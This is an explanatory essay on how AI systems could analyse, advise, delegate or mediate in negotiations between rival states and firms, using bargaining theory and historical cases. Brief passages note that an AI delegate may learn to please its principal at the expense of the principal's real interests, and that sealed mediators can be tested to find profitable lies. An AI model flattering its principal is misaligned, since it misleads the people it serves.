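# AI for strategic analysis, deliberation and negotiation between rivals

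## How rivals bargain, and the roles AI can take

Rivals are parties whose aims partly conflict, who trust each other little and who have no court to enforce their agreements. Two nuclear powers, for example, may both want a slower arms race but disagree about who should slow down first. States are the standard case, but governments and armed groups bargain under the same conditions, as do competing companies when their contracts would be hard to enforce. Rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, and bargaining theorists have closely studied why. Researchers and some working mediators now want to know whether AI systems can help, especially language models, which learn from text and then answer, draft and reason in ordinary language.

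### The basic terms and one example

A party's *position* is what it demands, and its *interest* is the reason it demands it. The handbook *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, made this distinction famous. It advises negotiators to look for interests that match or complement each other, according to the teaching text *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation*. The usual example is the Camp David talks of 1978. Egypt demanded the return of the whole Sinai peninsula and Israel refused, so their positions were incompatible. But Egypt cared most about sovereignty, according to TRANSCEND's *Camp David*, and Israel about keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. Israel agreed to withdraw completely and Egypt agreed to leave Sinai demilitarised, with a United Nations force to watch over it, as The Cairo Review's *Half Right and Still Waiting* recounts. Few disputes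 come down to two interests that fit together this well.

A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. It depends on what would happen without a deal. A state that can live comfortably with an arms race will hold out for more than one that is going bankrupt. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, and it can be empty. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a course sheet from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls such a range negative and notes that nobody will settle until at least one side changes its reservation value.

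Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating over inspections and missile limits. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about them. A puts 70 on inspections and 30 on missile limits, and B does the reverse. A state scores all the points it put on an issue if it gets its way entirely, and half of them if it gets half its way. A *package* is a combination of settlements, one for each issue.

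| Package | A's score | B's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each issue evenly | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 | 100 |
| A gets its way on inspections, B on missile limits | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| B gets its way on inspections, A on missile limits | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The even split wastes 20 points a side, although it looks fair and most delegations would probably be pleased with it. The second package is a *trade across issues* (also called logrolling), in which each state gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more. The last column shows *joint gains*, the total value a deal creates for all parties, as each party values it. Adding A's points to B's is a convenience, since the two states share no common unit, but the trade is better than the even split even without adding, because each state does better by its own count. *Challenging conventional explanations of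 international cooperation* criticizes much of the literature on international policy for missing this difference by sorting outcomes simply into cooperation and defection. Disputes vary in how much room they offer for trades, and if A and B had identical weights, there would be none because every package would total 100.

Whether both states would accept a package depends on their reservation values. If each state would reject anything under 40 points, the first two packages lie in the bargaining range and the third does not. If both minimums rise to 60, the even split also falls outside the range. Negotiators who take each issue separately and meet in the middle will then wrongly conclude that no deal exists. If both minimums were 75, there would be no deal, because the states would need 150 points between them and no package totals more than 140.

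### Why real talks are harder

With two issues, anyone can find the trade by hand. Ten issues with four possible settings each make 1,048,576 packages, and a delegation that spent one minute on each, day and night, would need almost two years to get through them. A computer can search them all quickly, provided that somebody supplies the scores to compare them by.

That is a lot to assume. Each side has to produce 40 numbers if the value of each setting does not depend on the others. If it does (inspections may matter more to a state when the missile limits are tight), the list could in principle run to the full million. A delegation also has good reason to keep its list secret, because a state that admits to caring little about missile limits can hardly ask for something in return when it gives way on them. *Private information* is what one party knows about its own strength, aims or reservation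 value and the other does not. The approach described in *Negotiation Analysis* allows for it, since it does not generally assume that all parties know all the elements of the game, and it studies how their perceptions of the bargaining range change.

The difficulty also explains why some projects combine different kinds of software. The Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft*, a research programme at Harvard, plans to use language models alongside numerical simulators and agent-based tools, which imitate many interacting parties. This seems sensible, because language models can process the speeches, drafts and conversations in which parties reveal their interests, while numerical software is better suited to searching through a million possible packages.

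States are also divided internally. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes many international negotiations as a *two-level game*, in which national leaders bargain abroad and at home at the same time. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement with each other. At Level II, each side has to ratify it at home. Putnam uses ratification to cover more than a vote in parliament, so it includes the decisions of an army that can block a treaty or trade unions that can refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme. Both sides have to ratify the identical text, so any amendment at home reopens the talks abroad. A side's *win-set* is the set of agreements that would pass at home, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. In the long talks over the Falklands before the war of 1982, Britain or Argentina rejected several tentative agreements for domestic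 reasons. Putnam judged that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that their win-sets did not overlap at all.

A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can help the negotiator who has one. Suppose A and B again have reservation values of 40, but A's legislature will reject any treaty that gives A less than half of what it wants on missile limits. The trade worth 70 to each is no longer possible. The best package B can push for falls from about 83 points to about 54, while A's best falls only from about 83 to about 73. The constraint therefore helps A's negotiator, as long as B still signs. If B's reservation value were 55, the bargaining range would be empty. American diplomats used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks, when the Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators.

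Leaders may also make a promise in good faith and then be unable to keep it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection to distinguish it from cheating. He concedes that outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened, because a leader who cheats can blame parliament for the failure.

Factions at home can also help a deal. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of its national product, the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan agreed to make new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The governments carried out nearly all of it. Putnam argues that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding, but could win the argument at home only if the policy was part of an international package. He presented the two tables as a metaphor and a first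 step towards a theory. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges his model using new archival research on the Vietnam talks.

In the nuclear test ban talks of 1962 and 1963, neither side could see the other's limits, and an attempted trade failed. The United States and Britain wanted a ban that covered underground tests, but instruments of the time could not reliably tell these from earthquakes, so they asked for inspections on Soviet soil. Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, recalls the talks as a member of that agency's staff. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had privately named three as enough. Kennedy's government had recently asked for twenty, and the president believed the Senate would never approve so few as Khrushchev offered. In his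 reply Kennedy (1963) called inspections essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but because a reliable agreement depended on them. Khrushchev could not tell how much each reason mattered. The following April, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the State Department told diplomats in Moscow to explain, if the question arose, that Washington had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four.

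By then the positions had hardened at seven inspections against three, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time. At talks in New York in January 1963, the Americans and British had offered to accept fewer inspections in return for better ones. The Soviet delegates apparently had orders to discuss only the number, and the talks broke up. Khrushchev had made his offer at some risk to his standing with the military and the Politburo, and Goodby thinks the refusal deeply offended him. The parties reached a treaty that July, after ten days of talks in Moscow, by leaving underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for the inspections. A search through every combination of inspection terms would have missed that treaty, because reaching it required changing the list of issues. Goodby's agency had drafted the narrower text a year before.

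### Four roles for an AI system

An AI system could play four roles in talks like these, and the same language model could fill any of them. The roles differ in whom the system serves, what information it can access and who is harmed by its mistakes.

| Role | Serves | Sees | Who can suffer if it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whoever commissions the analysis | Public records, and any files the client adds | The client; also the rival, if a false alarm leads to threats |
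| Adviser | One party | That party's aims, limits and plans | That party, and the people it negotiates for |
| Delegate | One party | That party's instructions, and the offers on the table | That party, if a bad deal binds it; the other side, if the deal then collapses |
| Mediator | All the parties | What each party confides, possibly its secrets | Any of the parties; outsiders, if the deal comes at their expense |

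An *analyst* forecasts, models or lists options but takes no part in the talks. Jeffrey Seul, a mediator who lectures at Harvard Law School, told a Belfer Center session on AI and peace negotiations that he has used language models this way to help him find blind spots and generate options in conflicts between parties with very different worldviews. He insisted that people assess the output critically, and he sees limits in conflicts over sacred values. Martin Wählisch, who used to lead an innovation unit in the United Nations' political department, warned the same audience that the companies behind the models may embed their own interests in mediation tools. A government that acts on a wrong forecast of its rival's intentions can also start a crisis, so the analyst role carries risk even though it looks like the safest of the four.

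An *adviser* counsels one party while a person does the negotiating. Possible users include aid workers who bargain with armed groups or local officials for access to civilians. Ma, Mei and colleagues worked out a design with 32 experienced negotiators of this kind in *ChatGPT, Don’t Tell Me What to Do*. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) describes these negotiators as preparing for conversations that they must conduct, revise and defend themselves. They value AI for finding and organising information but resist systems that turn judgements about context into instructions. An adviser is of limited use unless it knows the party's reservation value, the least that party would settle for, and this makes its files worth spying on.

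A *delegate* negotiates on behalf of one party. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) built one for a game in which three players swap coloured chips whose value to each player is private. Their "Advisor" suggests an offer that the player may refuse, and their "Coach" comments on an offer the player has drafted, so both are advisers in the sense above. Their "Delegate" makes the move itself while the player watches, so it differs from an adviser in that the player no longer makes the final decision.

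*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of designs from the research organisation Forethought, describes a looser arrangement in which the delegate questions its principal, bargains with the other side's delegate and returns with a proposal. Forethought considers making such a system pursue the principal's real interests an unsolved problem, since it may instead learn to please the principal in the short term. Between states, anything the delegates agreed would still need domestic approval, the second table in Putnam's model.

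A *mediator*, human or machine, serves all the parties and has no stake in the outcome. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) interviews each party alone before the talks. It is instructed to ask about preferences, priorities and boundaries and to avoid suggesting outcomes. A second AI system checks each message before the user sees it. Oddly for a role that depends on trust, the mediator is also instructed not to mention that it is an AI when it introduces itself, though it must answer honestly if asked.

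Forethought's version of the mediator does more. It hears each side's secrets, passes none of them on, and searches for deals to propose. This gives the parties a reason to lie to it. Suppose the mediator always proposes the package that gives A and B the highest equal scores. If both tell the truth, that is the trade worth 70 to each. If A claims to care equally about both issues, the mediator will give A everything it wants on inspections and, to make up for A's apparently lower score, a sixth of what it wants on missile limits. By its true weights, A now gets 75 and B gets about 58, so the total falls from 140 to about 133. If both states tell this lie, the good trade and the even split get the same scores, and the mediator can't tell which is better.

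Forethought accepts that a party will sometimes gain by lying under any design that finds most of the good deals, and hopes to make such cases rare. It also says that the security needed for high-stakes use does not exist today. Even a flawless mediator could harm people, since companies could use one to fix prices and plotters could use one to plan a coup.

Evidence about these roles comes from games, experiments with people and working diplomacy, which support different kinds of conclusions. In a game like Zhu and colleagues', the researchers assign the values, so they can calculate the best possible result and measure how far the players fall short of it. Zhu and colleagues caution that they studied one stylised game and that other settings may differ. An experiment with volunteers can show whether people use a system well, but the volunteers usually have little at stake. A foreign ministry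 or a mediator like Seul can report on real, high-stakes disputes, but nobody knows how much weight the parties truly give each issue or can rerun the talks without the AI.

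## What bargaining theory says AI could change

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) identified three obstacles that could still prevent rational leaders from reaching such an agreement. Leaders may have private information and a motive to misstate it. They may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and the other knows this. Or the issue may be indivisible, so that it allows no compromise. AI could do a lot to reduce some of these obstacles but very little to reduce others.

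### Disagreements about who would win

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a territory, and a settlement is the share that goes to A. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and war would cost each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 minus 0.1, or 0.5. B can expect 0.4 minus 0.1, or 0.3, so it would rather concede anything up to 0.7 than fight. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists whatever the odds of winning. The result assumes that leaders aren't risk-seeking. It also assumes that each state is a single actor, which leaves out the domestic politics in Putnam's two-level game.

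Now suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chances at 0.5. A demands at least 0.7 and B concedes at most 0.6, so no deal is acceptable to both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.3) exceeds the combined costs of war (here 0.2).

Better analysis could fix this. If an analyst convinced A that its true chance was 0.6, A would accept a share as low as 0.5. Both sides would then prefer any split between 0.5 and 0.6 to war, even if B did not change its mind. Correcting only B would do less, because B would then concede at most 0.7, which is exactly A's minimum, and neither side would gain anything by signing.

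Whether an analyst can do this depends on why the estimates differ. According to Fearon, leaders may believe their own propaganda, military staffs may read the same facts differently because wars are complicated, or one side may know something the other does not. AI looks most useful when staffs read the same facts differently. Fearon doesn't count these as strictly rational disagreements, but he suspects they may cause more trouble than military secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders who met unexpectedly firm resistance in a crisis should have concluded the enemy was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which they did. This is encouraging for AI analysts, although leaders who ignore that kind of evidence may ignore a machine's forecast too.

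Improving only one side's estimate can even make a deal impossible. Suppose both states put A's chance of winning a war at 0.5, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. A then acquires a better AI system and correctly learns that its chance is 0.75. It now demands at least 0.65, but B will still concede at most 0.6.

Something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japanese intelligence had given the army a clear picture of Russian strength in northeast Asia, and Japan knew far better than any European power how good its own untested army was. The army's chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of victory if Japan attacked immediately. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused repeated offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had no good way to correct them. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast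 about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

### Bluffs

States that agree about the odds can still miscalculate, because neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer. In the earlier case, A would win with probability 0.6. Suppose A now thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that war would cost B 0.1 and a 60 per cent chance that it would cost B 0.3. If A demands 0.7, B gives in either way. If A demands 0.9, B gives in only if its cost is 0.3 and otherwise fights. Demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A, which is more than 0.7, so a rational A will run a 40 per cent risk of war.

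B can't persuade A to make the smaller demand by declaring that it is ready to fight. B would declare this whether its costs of fighting were high or low, since it wants the smaller demand in both cases, so A learns nothing from the declaration. Fearon proves that costless statements of this kind leave the risk of war unchanged, provided A does not choose its demands at random.

In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A language model that had read every cable would also have had difficulty telling whether the warning was sincere, because a bluff can use identical words. Expensive acts such as mobilising troops carry more information, since a bluffer would hesitate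 to pay for them. An AI analyst could usefully track such acts, but once troops are mobilising, war is also closer.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Commitment problems can arise even when both sides know everything. Suppose A wins a war with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. If A needs a share of at least 0.65 to hold back and B will concede at most 0.55, no split is stable, even though the states agree on every number. Fearon doubted that the advantage of a surprise attack is often this large. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems worse.

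Fearon considered shifts in power more common. His model of them has infinitely many periods, but two years are enough to show how it works. Each year, states A and B divide a territory's income, which is worth 1. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3 and a war next year with probability 0.8. A war this year decides who gets the income in both years, so by attacking now B can expect 2 × 0.7, minus the 0.1 it loses by fighting, or 1.3. If B waits, A will demand 0.9 next year and leave it 0.1. Even if A gives B all of this year's income, B ends up with only 1.1, so it attacks. Both states would prefer a deal that gave B 0.7 each year to a war, but nothing would stop A from demanding more once it was strong. Fearon stresses that B need not expect A ever to attack, because B fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later.

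Accurate forecasting makes this worse. B attacks because it correctly foresees A's rise, and a forecast that missed the rise would have kept the peace for another year. A limit on A's growth would help. If A held its chance of victory next year down to 0.5, B could expect 0.4 next year and up to 1.4 in total, which is more than it would get from war. A has a reason to accept such a limit, because B would otherwise attack while A is still weak. But B has to be able to check that A is keeping to the limit, and to detect any breach while B is still strong enough to respond. AI could help inspectors with that, but there is no court to enforce the limit, and AI can't fill that role. Researchers can avoid this problem in the board game Diplomacy by changing the rules to include contracts that automatically penalize cheating.

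Fearon found indivisible issues the least convincing explanation for war. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. States can often get round indivisibility by adding money or other issues to the deal, and software could help them search for what to add. They could also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems, and a lottery shows how the commitment problem can arise. Suppose A and B agree to award an indivisible prize to A with probability 0.6. Before the draw, both prefer this to war, since A expects 0.6 from the draw and 0.5 from war, while B expects 0.4 from the draw and 0.3 from war. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by keeping its word and can still expect 0.5 by fighting.

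### Why no mediator can find every good deal

Human mediators have long dealt with secrets by asking each party to confide in them. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) works out the most that this can achieve. It takes the simplest case, in which a seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows their own reservation value, which is what the object is worth to them, but has only a rough idea of the other's. Both report their values in confidence to a broker, who decides whether the object is sold and at what price.

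Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no trading procedure can meet four conditions at once if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them might occur. The conditions are that honesty is each trader's best policy as long as the other is honest, that neither trader expects to lose by taking part, that the traders need no money from outside, and that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

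To see why, suppose the broker tries to pay for honesty when the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer. If the price depends on what the buyer reports, the buyer will report less than 0.8. The broker can instead charge the buyer the seller's figure, 0.5, and pay the seller the buyer's figure, 0.8. Neither trader's report then affects that trader's own price, so neither gains by lying. But the broker is 0.3 short, which is the entire gain from the trade. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the shortfall averages 1/6 per negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no fully efficient scheme can keep both traders honest with a smaller average subsidy.

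Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. If the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This loses 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent. A simple game with sealed bids does equally well. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. When both play their best strategies, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a total gain of 0.2.

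*No mediator, human or AI, can make honesty always the best strategy and also reach every good deal.* This limit covers every way of bargaining, including months of conversation, because a broker who knew how the parties would behave could ask for their values and work out the result for them. In this standard case, even an infinitely clever AI mediator could not do better than two sealed bids. The lie from the inspections example, in which A pretended to care equally about both issues, worked for the same basic reason.

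There are exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every trade that would benefit both sides, and neither has a reason to lie. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists others. Trade becomes nearly efficient with large numbers of buyers and sellers, but that doesn't help two rivals. It can also be fully efficient when the expected gains are large and an outsider with no private information can cover the shortfall. In diplomacy, a rich ally might be that outsider.

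Having several things to trade may also help. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that the result depends on who owns what. Someone who owns two different assets that can substitute for each other may be happy to sell one and keep the other, which makes it cheaper to get that owner to take part. If the two assets are identical, the original difficulty returns. Treaties that cover several issues might benefit similarly, but a treaty is very different from a sale of assets, so I would not rely on the comparison.

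Software could also help indirectly, as a mediator that finds a valuable trade across issues and so gives the parties more to lose by holding out. Fearon cites Myerson and Satterthwaite for the suggestion that private information does more damage when the bargaining range is narrow, and in their standard case the trades that fail are the ones that would gain the parties little.

### A mediator in a sealed computer

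Parties also have reason to withhold information because their rival may use it even if the talks fail. An inventor, for example, has to describe an idea to sell it, and the buyer can then take the idea without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson et al., 2025) proposes that both parties send AI agents into a sealed computing environment, where the agents examine the invention and negotiate. The environment releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and releases neither if they don't.

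Japan's war plan in 1904 was the same kind of secret, so rival states might be able to use a similar arrangement. It would work roughly as follows when combined with the neutral mediator in Forethought's coordination sketches.

1. The parties agree on a program: which language model to use, what instructions to give it and what kinds of answer may leave the machine. Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, who suggest using capable models as trusted third parties, also want the system to keep no memory of earlier sessions.
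2. The program runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that outside software can neither read nor alter, even if the computer's owner controls that software.
3. Each party checks what is running by sending the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key, and sends them back. A matching fingerprint shows that the program is the agreed one, and the random number shows that the reply is not an old recording.
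4. Each party sends in its reservation value, priorities and conditions through an encrypted channel. A condition might be that it will cut its missiles only if the other side does.
5. The model searches for packages that every party prefers to no deal. It releases one of them, or a bare statement that it found none.
6. The machine deletes the secrets, and the governments decide whether to sign.

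Cryptographers can compute with secret inputs without relying on a special chip, but their standard methods need a precisely defined calculation. These methods can establish whether two numbers overlap, but not whether one side's exemption for "research" is compatible with the other side's ban on testing. A language model can run under this kind of encryption, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that it takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 200 seconds per token, a proposal of 1,000 tokens would take more than two days.

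Duddu and He built a prototype that uses sealed hardware instead. They found that a model's answers can still reveal secrets even when the computer is sealed, so they trained the model to resist attempts to extract secrets and added a monitor that rewords any answer containing them. They report negligible leakage, with a loss of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks. The prototype's uses include answering questions about confidential documents and finding what several private lists have in common, and the secrets it protects are things like names and places. In a negotiation, the secret is often a number that the proposed deal itself reveals, and rewording the deal can't hide it.

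### Where the sealed mediator is weak

Experiments have begun to measure how well language models mediate, but some difficulties would remain even with an excellent model. For example, the chip's signature proves only which program is running. If training has biased the model towards one side's view of the world, the chip will certify it just as reliably as an unbiased one.

The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He assume that they do, and give Intel and Nvidia as examples. Both companies are American, so a Chinese or Russian delegation would have to believe that the US government could never get the signing keys. Duddu and He also leave out side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from clues such as how long the chip takes or how much power it uses. That is reasonable for a prototype, but intelligence services would be likely to try such attacks.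 Forethought suggests research into proving what code is running on a physical computer in the room with both parties. This would make tampering harder, though the parties would still have to agree on where to buy the computer.

Letting both sides inspect the model could also help them lie to it. Nobody can reliably tell from a language model's files whether it is neutral, so the parties would have to test it on mock negotiations. A state with its own copy could then try out thousands of false submissions and choose the one that gets it the best deal. Forethought hopes to design mediators so that parties struggle to tell when lying would benefit them, but a party with a copy could find out by testing. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but then neither side could check whether it is neutral. I don't see an obvious solution.

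Agents sent into a sealed environment also have trouble telling whether it is really sealed. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the seller's agent receives instructions explaining the sealed environment, along with a message from the buyer. Anyone could show an agent the same text on an ordinary computer. One possible early project Forethought lists is a system that tries to tell real environments from counterfeit ones.

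Failed talks also reveal information. If A's true minimum is 0.5 and the mediator finds no deal, A learns that B would concede less than 0.5. If A can retry with different minimums while B's entry stays the same, A can halve the uncertainty each time and locate B's limit to within 0.02 in six attempts. The parties would therefore need to restrict the number of attempts.

A successful mediation can reveal even more. Suppose the mediator always proposes the midpoint of the bargaining range. If A enters 0.5 and receives a proposal of 0.6, A can work out that B would have accepted 0.7. This matters less in Stephenson and colleagues' scheme, because the machine releases the payment and the secret together, which completes the deal. But governments still have to ratify a treaty, so A could refuse to sign and hold out for 0.7.

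Confidentiality also doesn't remove the desire for better terms. A buyer's agent can test an invention inside the sealed environment, so a seller can't easily pass off a worthless one. A mediator could perhaps examine a war plan in the same way, but no document proves what a leader would settle for. I therefore expect sealed mediators to help more with disputes about strength than with those about willingness to fight. The 1904 case would still have been hard. A mediator might have studied Japan's plan and told Russia only that the odds were about even. Russia would have had to believe that the plan was real, and the estimate alone might have prompted it to reinforce its garrisons.

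One side may also have the stronger AI. Stephenson and colleagues find that their scheme tolerates a broad range of errors by the agents because of safeguards such as a maximum budget and a minimum acceptable result. A state could likewise forbid its delegate to accept anything below the state's reservation value. In the first example, where the range was 0.5 to 0.7, the state with the weaker AI could then lose at most 0.2 compared with its best possible deal. But this protection fails if the stronger system persuades the other state that its own prospects are worse than they are, or hides a loophole in the treaty that the weaker system misses. Forethought expects unequal access because some of these tools could be expensive to run, and thinks diplomats will probably adopt them later than businesses.

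### Restraint, cartels and coups

AI development itself provides the strongest motive for building such tools. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the series that includes the coordination sketches, presents the tools as a way to help people get through a transition they poorly understand. Forethought argues that competition will probably push AI developers to move as fast as possible, and that much better coordination may be close to necessary to avoid this.

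Suppose two companies would each pause a dangerous line of research if the other did. Neither wants to say so first, because its rival might take the offer as a sign of weakness and speed up. A mediator that revealed their willingness only if both were willing would remove that fear, but each company would still gain by secretly carrying on. States have the same problem with higher stakes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the AI race and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If a lead in AI shifted military power as abruptly as A's jump from 0.3 to 0.8, a state falling behind would have the same reasons to attack as B.

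Restraint therefore needs monitoring as well as mediation. In Forethought's design, A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reviews all of A's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then gives both parties a report that answers the questions and states how satisfied the auditor is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to distort its conclusions. Afterwards, the auditor's servers delete A's data. An auditor like this could tell B whether A had exceeded a limit on computing power without revealing what A was building. Forethought considers the really useful versions difficult, because they may need to be very reliable, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits. A state that wanted to cheat would prepare its files to mislead the auditor, and a single false alarm might end the agreement.

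The same tools would help price-fixers and coup plotters, and Forethought worries that AI companies could also use them to collude against the rest of society. Private information currently protects the public from such plots. An officer who would join a coup can't safely ask whether his colleagues would too, since any of them might report him. A mediator that revealed the names only once enough officers had signed up would remove most of that danger, and it would be just as useful to companies that want to fix prices.

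Forethought would still go ahead with these tools, carefully, because it expects somebody to build them anyway and thinks that potential victims could also use them to organise. It adds that some uses, such as helping groups to deliberate in public, leave little room for abuse, although it regards the overall balance as an open question. I find the point about public uses less reassuring than it sounds, because arms control and restraint between AI developers depend on the confidential tools. An agreement to slow down AI research would look much like a cartel to the mediator, since in both cases competitors meet in secret and agree to produce less. The two differ in how they affect everybody else, which a mediator that serves only the parties has no instruction to consider. Some outside authority would have to decide which deals a confidential mediator may look for and see enough of its work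 to enforce the decision, so the parties could no longer count on complete secrecy.

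## Computer models in treaty and peace negotiations

A computer can compare packages of terms only after somebody has given it numbers, and rivals have good reason to distrust each other's numbers. In the late 1970s, delegates drafting a treaty on the use of the oceans at a United Nations conference partly avoided this problem. A computer model helped them with one of the most technical disputes, but it covered only the finances of seabed mining and left out what any government wanted.

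### What a seabed mine could afford to pay

Manganese nodules, lumps of rock containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, lie on the deep ocean floor beyond any country's waters. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the world treat the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind" and mine it for the benefit of everyone, particularly poorer countries. *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa, 1999) describes the split that followed. Some developing countries, such as India and Kuwait, wanted an international authority strong enough to run mines itself. The industrialised countries, the only ones with the means to mine, wanted an authority that did little more than register claims or issue licences. The two sides also disagreed about how much a mining company should pay the authority.

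J. D. Nyhart and his research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a model of such a mine's finances. *Deep ocean mineral mining* (1978) introduced it as a tool for investigating costs, rates of return and the economic effects of policy options. The model assumed an operation that handled three million tons of nodules a year for 25 years. It estimated the initial investment, running costs and cash flow from assumptions about technology and financing. It then calculated measures of profitability such as the internal rate of return, the yearly rate that a project earns on the money tied up in it. Delegates could propose a fee and see how it changed that rate.

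*Getting to Yes* describes how a computer model influenced negotiations between India and the United States over mining fees. India had proposed that companies pay an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed that India's proposed fee, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, and the Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. It also showed that companies could afford some initial fee, and the American delegates, who had relied mostly on the mining companies for information, changed their position too.

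The timing of the fee matters because companies and governments value early money differently. For a company that needs to earn 15 per cent a year on its investment, paying $60 million five years before production costs as much as paying $121 million when production starts. If the authority counts interest at only 5 per cent, the early payment is worth the same to it as $77 million at the start of production. Both sides would therefore prefer any fee between $77 million and $121 million, paid when production starts, to India's original proposal. The authority would get nothing if the mine never opened, but the range is wide enough to compensate it for that risk.

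The 1982 treaty moved most of the payments to the years of production. It set a fixed fee of $1 million a year and let the company choose either a charge on the value of its metals, which started at 5 per cent and later rose to 12 per cent, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits that increased with its rate of return. These terms made it easier for people who disagreed about the future of mining to sign the same text, because pessimists expected the company to pay little and optimists expected the authority to collect a lot.

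In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined this negotiation and three others in which models played a part. He concluded that a model can do some of a mediator's work if it seems independent and credible. Negotiators can use it to find joint gains and to abandon entrenched positions without conceding to their opponents. An Indian delegate who would have looked weak lowering a fee because the Americans objected could instead say that he had learned something from a calculation. It must also have helped that the results were awkward for both sides. Sebenius took part in the talks, so he had inside knowledge but was not a detached judge of how much the model mattered.

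The work could be independent without neutral funding. MIT Sea Grant (1984) lists the US Departments of Commerce and State among the supporters of a later stage. Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, puts more weight on the parties' involvement. He says all of them have to accept the use of models, understand them at some level and feel that the process belongs to them. He warns against leaving the work to each delegation's technicians, who are no better than politicians at ignoring their own interests, and whose results acquire a "false aura of objectivity". He also describes cases where each side brings its own model and uses it to confuse or bully the other, which earlier writers had called "the battle of the printout".

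A model can be wrong even if negotiators agree on it. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* estimated that a mine would need a gross investment of almost $1.5 billion in 1980 dollars and earn less than $100 million a year after tax, a return it considered unsatisfactory. No commercial mine has opened, so the model has not been tested against actual results. Greenpeace (2026) reported in February that the seabed authority had not yet approved a contract for commercial exploitation. Sharing one set of figures was enough for the delegates to agree on payments, even if some of the figures were wrong.

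The computer model was not enough to get the treaty accepted. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy rejected the text in 1982. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) trace the main industrialised countries' refusal to the rules for making decisions about the seabed. The countries that expected to pay for the mines did not want others to outvote them, and estimates of cash flow could not change that. Sebenius had written that the rationality that models offer may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash.

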